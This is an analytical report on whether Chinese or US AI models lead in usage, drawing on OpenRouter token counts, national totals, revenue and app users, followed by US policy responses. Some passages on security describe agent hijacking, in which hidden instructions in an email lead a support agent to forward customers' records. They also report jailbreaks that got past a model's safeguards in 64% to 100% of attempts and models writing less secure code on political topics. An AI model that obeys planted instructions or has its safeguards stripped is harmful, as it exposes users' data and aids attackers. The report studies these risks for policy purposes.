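| All use in China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion a day | Over 3,500 | 24 |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | June 2026 | Over 180 trillion a day | Over 1,260 | 8.6 |
| Google's API | October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | About 320 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion a day | 60 | 0.4 |
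| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | Over 500 trillion in total | 19 | 0.1 |

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported the Google figure, which was 40% higher than three months before. Yang gives the figures for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's comes from an earnings call in July 2025, just after its financial year ended. If it covered the full year instead of six months, Microsoft's weekly rate would be below 10 trillion.

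ByteDance announced its total on 23 June at a conference held by Volcano Engine, its cloud business. 李 (2026) reported in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* that the total was 1,500 times the May 2024 figure of 120 billion tokens a day.

Some of the figures overlap. ByteDance's tokens are presumably part of the Chinese total, and a Gemini request made through OpenRouter should appear in both Google's and OpenRouter's figures. Without ByteDance, the rows add up to about 3,900 trillion tokens a week, and OpenRouter's 146 trillion is 3.7% of that. The true share was almost certainly lower, because the sum leaves out Anthropic, Amazon, the US chat apps and any growth since the older figures.

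Comparing figures from a single month avoids some of the problem with dates. 宋 put OpenRouter's total for the week of 22 to 28 June at 46.7 trillion tokens, or 1.3% of the Chinese national figure alone.

But OpenRouter is much larger relative to the US companies' APIs. If API traffic at OpenAI and Microsoft had grown 3.3-fold since they reported their figures, as Google's has since late 2025, the three companies' APIs would have handled about 580 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's traffic in the 22nd week was a quarter of that.

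OpenRouter has also been catching up. Google's API handled 14 trillion tokens a day in the last quarter of 2025, about 14 times OpenRouter's traffic in late November of that year. By the first week of December 2026, OpenRouter processed nearly three quarters as many tokens as Google's API had in October. Calling OpenRouter a tiny sample is much less fair now than it was a year ago.

### What the Chinese national total counts

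The Chinese total affects estimates of OpenRouter's share the most and is the hardest to interpret. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reported that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of the year. It reached 140 trillion by March 2026, according to Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration.

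The source of the later figure, 500 trillion, is less clear. *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), credits the state broadcaster CCTV and names no agency. *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper 人民日报, gives the same figure for June, also without saying who calculated it. CCTV was still presenting it as the latest number in mid-November, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

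The June total may include kinds of use that the March total didn't. ByteDance said in early April that its Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, which left about 20 trillion of the March total for all other companies in China. In June, ByteDance accounted for 180 trillion of the 500 trillion total, which left 320 trillion for the others. If both totals cover the same kinds of use, the other companies' use grew 16-fold in three months, which seems less likely.

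A much narrower count covers only models on China's public clouds. They processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, or about 37 trillion a week, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), and Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the total. At the national rate for the end of 2025, China would have used 1,944 trillion tokens in 20 days. The cloud count presumably covers work that outside companies pay for and excludes ByteDance's use of its models in its own apps.

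The cloud count is closer to what OpenRouter measures. OpenRouter's 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 were about a fifth of the Chinese clouds' weekly average for the year, although the clouds' usage was probably well above that average by then. OpenRouter's share of all AI use is therefore very small, but its share of what companies buy through an API could be several times larger.

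### Apps, video and other differences in definition

The Google, OpenAI and Microsoft figures in the table cover APIs, while the Chinese and ByteDance totals seem to include consumer apps. Comparing 3,500 trillion Chinese tokens with about 400 trillion US ones would leave out all use of ChatGPT and the Gemini app.

Video makes the comparison harder. Yang attributes most of ByteDance's growth to AI-generated video and writes that one video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million, one video would use as many tokens as 230 average agent requests on OpenRouter, and nine million such videos a day would account for all of Doubao's tokens.

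Video may not be as dominant as Yang suggests, since the Securities Times report from June also lists programming and agents as reasons for the growth. ByteDance's total doesn't show how many tokens went to each, and a token of video represents quite different work from a token of computer code.

TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, notes that the national figure measures how much models process, not how many people use them. It doesn't measure useful work either. Yang gives the example of shopping sites where programs bargain with each other, using large numbers of tokens without producing a sale.

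### How much of each country's use reaches OpenRouter

We can use these totals to roughly estimate the two shares in the formula. CodeSOTA's April data imply that Google's models processed about 2.6 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter. Google's API was then handling between 98 trillion tokens a week, its level in late 2025, and 230 trillion, its level in July. OpenRouter therefore carried between 1% and 3% of Google's API traffic.

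If use inside China counts, OpenRouter probably understates Chinese models' share of the world's tokens. The listed Chinese models had 20.39 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last full week of June, equal to 0.6% of China's national total. All the tokens on the platform that week, including those of non-Chinese models, would equal only 1.3%.

Outside China, OpenRouter probably overstates Chinese models' share of use. Space Bunny is the only Chinese model for which we have both an OpenRouter figure and a total. About a quarter of its traffic went through OpenRouter, compared with 1% to 3% of Google's. Space Bunny was free and available in few places, so an established model such as DeepSeek's probably sends a smaller share through OpenRouter. Still, the gap is so large that correcting for it could easily reverse a two-to-one lead.

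Chinese models handled about 99 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 22nd week, counting Space Bunny and assuming that usage of less popular models was split between Chinese and other models as it was among those ranked 10th to 20th. If OpenRouter carried about a quarter of their API use outside China, as it did for Space Bunny, the total was very roughly 380 trillion tokens.

Google's latest API figure and OpenAI's year-old one also add up to 380 trillion. Any growth at OpenAI since then, or even a little use of Anthropic's models, would put US models ahead. But if only a tenth of established Chinese models' traffic goes through OpenRouter, their total would be nearly 1,000 trillion and they might well be ahead. US models probably lead in API use outside China, though these figures are too uncertain to prove it.

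### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, a US company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. 华侨网 reported that DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway began to rise in May and June 2026, a few months after Chinese models first took the lead on OpenRouter.

Harpreet Arora, who heads Vercel's infrastructure for agents, told CNBC that daily tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold within a week of its release in June, while the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. Average use per customer must therefore have fallen by about two thirds, which suggests that many of the new customers were only trying it out. Arora thought price was a key reason for the growth.

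GLM-5.2 also grew on OpenRouter, where its use rose 66% in the week of 22 to 28 June and it ranked seventh, with 2.11 trillion tokens. Vercel's growth rates don't show which country's models had more use, because a new model starts with almost none and its use can still be small after a 27-fold rise. TechNode reported Tencent's announcement that Hunyuan 3 had 68 times as many calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, but that multiple doesn't show how much Hunyuan 3 was used either.

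Like OpenRouter's customers, Vercel's have chosen a service that makes models easy to compare. Vercel's data can therefore help show whether OpenRouter's customers differ from other gateway users, but not whether gateway users differ from other people who use AI models.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the best-known site for downloading open-weight models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of all downloads from the site. The US share could have been as high as 59%, so this figure alone doesn't establish which country was ahead.

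Downloads are also a poor guide to how much people use a model. A company can download a model once and run it for millions of requests, while an automated test may download it every night and hardly use it. The comparison also leaves out closed-weight models such as Claude and Gemini.

华侨网 quotes Hugging Face's head of machine learning as saying that more companies want cheaper AI that they can control and adapt, which now usually means a Chinese model. Hugging Face benefits when companies choose open-weight models, so its staff have a stake in the trend, but they are also well placed to notice it.

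### What companies pay

Payment data suggest that Chinese models play a smaller role among US businesses than on OpenRouter. In Ramp's card data for July, about 94% of the businesses that bought AI didn't pay for a model-serving platform. They may have used Chinese models in other ways, such as through a large cloud company, but most probably bought from US developers.

a16z's survey of large companies is less useful here, because a company with Claude, Gemini and GPT would count in the same way as one with Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek.

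Revenue is hard to compare because the companies report it differently. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $30.71 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. That figure includes storage, ordinary computing and much else besides AI models.

Doubao Work's corporate customers were paying at a rate of more than 2 billion yuan a year in November, or about $75 million a quarter. If 1% of Google Cloud's revenue came from selling access to models, that would be about four times as much. ByteDance also sells models through Volcano Engine, which the Doubao Work figure doesn't seem to include, so this isn't a full comparison of the two companies. Still, the gap suggests that Chinese developers have found it much harder to earn money from their traffic.

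凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report that more than 200 million people used the main Doubao app each day in the first half of 2026, but the app brought in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than a tenth of a US cent per user per day.

### People who use chat apps

Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier. Doubao's 200 million is a daily figure, so the two can't be compared directly.

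US apps probably have more users worldwide, though Chinese apps lead in China. Doubao would need about a billion monthly users to match Gemini, five times its number of daily users. That is roughly 70% of China's population, which seems unlikely for an app used mainly in China. The US total would also include ChatGPT, and the Chinese total would include DeepSeek's app and several others.

The table brings these measures together. It shows the leader only as firmly as the figures allow.

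| Measure | Date | Main figures | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for listed models on OpenRouter | 21–27 September 2026 | China 62.22 trillion, US 14.2 trillion | China |
| All reported tokens, per week | 2025 to October 2026 | China over 3,500 trillion, three US companies' APIs about 400 trillion | Probably China, but US apps are missing |
| API tokens outside China | 2025 to October 2026 | Rough estimate from OpenRouter, Google and OpenAI figures | Probably the US |
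| Vercel's gateway | May–June 2026 | DeepSeek's share rising, GLM-5.2 up 27-fold in a week | Not shown |
| Hugging Face downloads | 2026 | China 41% | Possibly China |
| US businesses' card payments | July 2026 | 6.1% of AI buyers paid for a model-serving platform | Probably the US |
| Revenue | July–November 2026 | Google Cloud $30.71 billion a quarter, Doubao Work about $75 million | Probably the US |
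| Chat app users | June–October 2026 | Gemini over 1 billion a month, Doubao over 200 million a day | Probably the US |

Chinese models tend to do best when usage is measured in tokens or downloads, and US models when it is measured in money. OpenRouter's own spending figures fit this pattern, with US models well ahead.

### OpenRouter as an early sign

OpenRouter data could still help forecast the whole market, even if it doesn't represent it today. OpenRouter customers can try a new model the day it comes out, while a large company that changes its AI supplier may have to negotiate a contract, complete a security review and rewrite some of its software. If both kinds of customer eventually want the same models, the change should show up on OpenRouter first.

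The timing offers some support for the idea that OpenRouter's customers moved to Chinese models before others did. Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter in February, DeepSeek's share on Vercel began to rise in May, and UBS's analyst thought large technology companies' interest in Chinese models accelerated in May and June. But new models could have caused all three changes even if OpenRouter's customers were not ahead. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in late April, just before its share rose on Vercel.

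OpenRouter also publishes unusually detailed data, with daily usage for each model, so an analyst can see within a week whether developers have adopted a new release. Google gives one figure for its whole API every few months, and ByteDance tends to announce totals when it launches a product. Many companies may be running the same open-weight model, so no single company could report its total usage.

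However, OpenRouter's customers may have different needs from other AI buyers, rather than just being earlier to adopt new models. A hospital that must keep records with an approved supplier won't necessarily follow a start-up that chooses whichever model is cheapest that week. Many companies also buy AI as part of a larger cloud contract, and a lower price per token might not be enough to make them leave it.

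Google's figures are the best available test of whether OpenRouter's customers are the first in a general move away from US models, and so far they support the sceptics' view. Such a move should have sharply slowed growth in the use of Google's API by the autumn. Growth did slow, from about 53% a quarter in the first half of 2026 to 40% in the three months to October, after eight months in which Chinese models had usually led on OpenRouter. But Google still added 90 trillion tokens a week in those three months, a larger increase than before and more than all the listed Chinese models processed on OpenRouter in the 22nd week. Google might have grown faster without Chinese competition, and it sells cheap models as well as expensive ones.

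## What governments and companies did with the finding

Much of the argument over the Chinese lead depends on where the tokens are processed, which the weekly count doesn't record. A request to a DeepSeek model may go to DeepSeek's own computers in China, or to an inference provider elsewhere without DeepSeek knowing.

### Who runs the model

When several providers offer the same open-weight model, OpenRouter chooses one for each request. According to its developer documentation in 2025, it first skipped providers with recent outages, then picked at random from the cheapest of the rest, with the odds weighted towards lower prices. A provider charging $1 per million tokens was four times as likely to get a request as one charging $2.

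Customers can override this default by listing the only providers they will accept, naming providers to avoid, or refusing any that store their text. Setting a preferred order is less strict, because OpenRouter may still send text to the Chinese developer if the preferred US provider returns an error. A company that can't send text to China should therefore list the providers it allows.

These settings help only if someone other than the developer runs the model. While Space Bunny was anonymous, outside providers couldn't download and host it, so customers could use it only by sending their text to a developer they couldn't identify.

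OpenRouter's ranking combines a model's usage across all its providers, so it doesn't show what share of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's tokens each kind of host processed. DeepSeek probably kept a good part of its own traffic, because the outside provider Doubleword charged far more for cache reads than DeepSeek did. That gave agent owners who cared only about cost good reason to stay with DeepSeek.

Liao writes in *China AI System #4* that many large companies prefer to buy a model through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, where it comes with the access controls, audit records and billing they already use. Others download models and run them themselves because their data has to stay on their premises or they want to customise the model.

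The choice of host removes some risks and leaves others:

| Risk | Developer runs the model in China | US provider runs it | Customer runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's text goes to China | Yes | Not in normal use | Not in normal use |
| The model has unwanted behaviour from its training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer can cut off access | Yes | Only to future versions | Only to future versions |

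### Data sent to China

The case against using DeepSeek's own service is fairly strong. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government designates as a Chinese military company. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. A coding agent may send a customer's source code to the service dozens of times during one task, and the customer can't check what happens to it afterwards.

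Minevich acknowledges that worries about data already limit the use of Chinese-hosted models in regulated Western industries, but argues that self-hosting "blunts much of that argument". Yuqi Cheng, an engineer at the consultancy Sinolytics, expects Chinese providers' success in Europe to depend on whether they can meet local rules and use European servers.

A downloaded model is only a set of numbers and can't send data anywhere by itself. But an agent built on it may be able to send emails or open web pages, so the model's behaviour still matters for data security.

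### Behaviour built into the weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has evaluated several Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on rented Nvidia chips instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results describe the model a US company would get from a US provider. CAISI estimated that the best US models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months.

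One of the tests most relevant to companies is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads. For example, a customer's email might contain hidden instructions for a support agent to forward other customers' records. CAISI evaluated models up to DeepSeek V3.1 and found DeepSeek's models "far more susceptible" to these attacks than leading US models.

CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. This suggests that vulnerability to hijacking depends at least partly on how much work a developer puts into security, so later versions could improve.

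Political bias is another concern. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China repeated an earlier finding that state-backed Chinese models "covertly censor and manipulate information". CAISI has tried to measure this bias with a "CCP alignment score", which it used to compare Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models. Censorship would matter much more in a history tutor than in a model handling refunds for holiday rentals, where it probably matters little.

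Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes research, cited by the two chairmen, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company's usual tests would miss this unless they included such topics. The research doesn't establish that anyone planted the flaw, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could unintentionally make its code less secure.

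### Attackers can use the models too

Open weights also let attackers remove a model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI judged the model's abilities similarly, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

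The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a US model announced five months earlier. Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates are close, and the disagreement is over whether half a year is enough time for defenders to prepare.

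The chairmen also pointed to attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. They cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious argument against releasing such models without stronger safeguards, but it has little to do with whether Airbnb should use one, because an attacker could download the model even if every US company stopped using it.

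### Dependence on a supplier

The chairmen's main argument is about dependence. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small US phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product.

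The chairmen expect the low prices to be temporary. They say leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. UBS found positive gross margins, but this is consistent with overall losses because those margins exclude research and training costs. The chairmen also note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

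The comparison with Huawei has limits because a customer can keep running a model it has already downloaded, even if the developer goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports. The customer would lose access to new versions, which could matter within months given how quickly OpenRouter's customers have changed models. But by then a competing developer, Chinese or American, might offer something better.

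DoorDash's evidence to the committees supports both sides. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use. The threshold for that was $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so the number of families doesn't show how heavily DoorDash relied on any of them. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately.

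### The House report of 20 November

Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published these arguments in a 50-page report after a seven-month investigation. The accompanying announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes one aim as checking whether US policy leaves companies to choose between expensive US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen had acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models could offer lower costs and more customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

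The chairmen's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US infrastructure. It used them in an assistant that handled about 80,000 interactions a day, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The chairmen found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

Airbnb's example offers little support for fears about data going to China, because the company chose an arrangement that avoids sending it there. Cursor better illustrates the difficulty of tracing which model a product uses, because the public learned of the Moonshot model behind its Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it.

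The chairmen did use adoption data, though not always from OpenRouter. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened the inquiry in April, cited a rise in Chinese models' share of global AI workloads from 1% to 30%. The 30% figure resembles one from the study of 2025 usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese models averaged only 13% of weekly tokens over the year. If that study was the source, "global AI workloads" was a considerable exaggeration. The November report instead cited Chinese models' 41% share of open-model downloads.

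*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work, from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow exceptions, from federal agencies' own systems. The chairmen did not propose a general ban on private use. They also want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

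The security argument for these limits doesn't require proof that a Chinese model has caused harm at a US company, because tests can miss rare behaviour and the damage from a mistake at a power company could far outweigh any saving on tokens. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities would ignore security problems to reduce their initial costs.

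Minevich argues against a wider ban on economic grounds, calling it "a tariff on your own developers" because US companies that lost access to cheap models would either pay more or do less with AI, while their foreign competitors could keep using them. In *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Li (2026) similarly argues that US start-ups pay for the restrictions.

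In practice, Minevich's and the chairmen's positions are fairly close. Minevich accepts limits for sensitive government and defence work, and both want more competitive US open-weight models. The chairmen reported that the best US open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. They asked President Trump to give US developers of such models access to federal computers and to tell agencies to use their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters itself added that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

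The administration was considering a milder measure requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters described it as a way to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. Congress had advanced a bill in September to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

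### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling US models on an industrial scale. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. For example, a developer might send a stronger model a million programming problems and train its own model to produce similar answers. The House chairmen wrote that Chinese developers had collected US models' outputs through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

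The agencies issued the advisory in the 20th week of the Chinese lead. Their accusation concerns how developers made the models, so OpenRouter's token counts, which measure usage, can neither support nor refute it. The evidence would have to come from accounts and requests at the US companies.

The US complaint is that a developer that spends heavily to train a model may lose customers to a rival that bought or fraudulently obtained the model's answers for a tiny fraction of that cost. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

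Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, before the advisory. AI developers do commonly use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. The defence doesn't address the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

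Distillation could help explain why cheap Chinese models became good enough for agents, but it explains less about their prices. DeepSeek's efficient design makes each request cheaper to process, wherever the company got its training data. The House report also cites a Forbes report that US data-labelling firms sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year, which suggests that the developers don't rely on copying alone.

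*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation, though Z.ai was already on the list. Companies on it generally can't buy US technology without a licence. Anthropic responded with technical measures, including one that prevents users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

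### Ergo and cheaper US models

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

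If the tenth refers to the cost of each attempt, a successful task would cost about 7.6 times as much on Opus as on Ergo. Opus would be cheaper overall if each failure cost the customer more than about 2.8 times the price of an Opus attempt. Ergo therefore suits the kind of routine work that has gone to Chinese models. It also gives companies that like open weights but worry about Chinese training an alternative, since running a Chinese model on a different host wouldn't address that worry.

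Amazon's pitch was clearly a response to the popularity of Chinese models. It didn't need OpenRouter's weekly count to notice that popularity, because as a large cloud company it can see what its own customers run. Ergo came out too late to have much effect on the figures available for early December.

The link between the Chinese lead and US price cuts is weaker. Anthropic cut prices with Opus 5.5, released in the 22nd week. The cuts helped agents most, a use in which Chinese models had gained a lot of traffic. But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google for those customers, so the timing alone doesn't show that Chinese competition caused the cuts.

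The cuts were also small compared with the price gap. An average agentic request would have cost about 52 times as much at Opus 5's prices as on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak, and 33 times as much at Opus 5.5's. According to Chu, usage of Opus 5.5 on OpenRouter doubled in the week of 5 to 11 October. Some of that growth would probably have happened at the old prices, because Opus 5.5 was a new and stronger model.

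US developers can compete on the cost of finished work without matching Chinese token prices. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Those tests predate V4.1 Flash and its very cheap cache reads, so they don't establish which country's models cost less for the same work today.

### How China presents the lead

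Chinese state media generally present the ranking as international recognition. In the Global Times, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called it an overall endorsement of Chinese models' capabilities, stability and value for money. Tian thought DeepSeek's lead was especially impressive because the company had raised its prices in August.

This argument has some merit. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models within minutes, yet Chinese models as a group kept their lead for months, mostly through paid use. Developers wouldn't keep paying for agents that repeatedly failed. But the August price rise is a poor example, because DeepSeek's share of tokens fell after it and recovered only after V4.1 Flash launched at lower prices.

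Hu Yanping of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, speaking to China Daily, attributed the lead to a wide choice of models, competitive prices, open-source releases and frequent updates. Hu said companies increasingly consider value for money and suitability for agents as well as raw intelligence.

Chinese officials have reasons to welcome the lead. According to the House chairmen, the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They see growing dependence in the popularity of open-weight models, which Chinese planners may regard as successful industrial policy.

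Some of the Chinese business press has been much less triumphant. Yicai Global wrote in September that Chinese models had kept their lead "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities", and by November it had also pointed out their weak revenue. Zhong Xinlong's warning against confusing usage with leadership appeared in China Daily itself.

The US and Chinese governments both worry that foreign coding tools could expose companies' work. Sinolytics reported that China's industry ministry had alleged a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude Code while US lawmakers were reviewing Chinese models. Chinese companies can't avoid the risk by downloading Claude and running it themselves, because its weights aren't public.

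### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports.

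The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. That aim is reasonable given what GLM-5.3 can do, and US officials share it. But the rules would also give Beijing more control over which future models foreigners can run themselves. Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

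The draft would change little for the models already leading OpenRouter's chart. A US provider could keep running weights that are already public, and a US developer could keep sending requests to DeepSeek in China. But if Beijing restricted a new model and refused a licence to release its weights, foreign customers might be able to use it only by sending their text to China.
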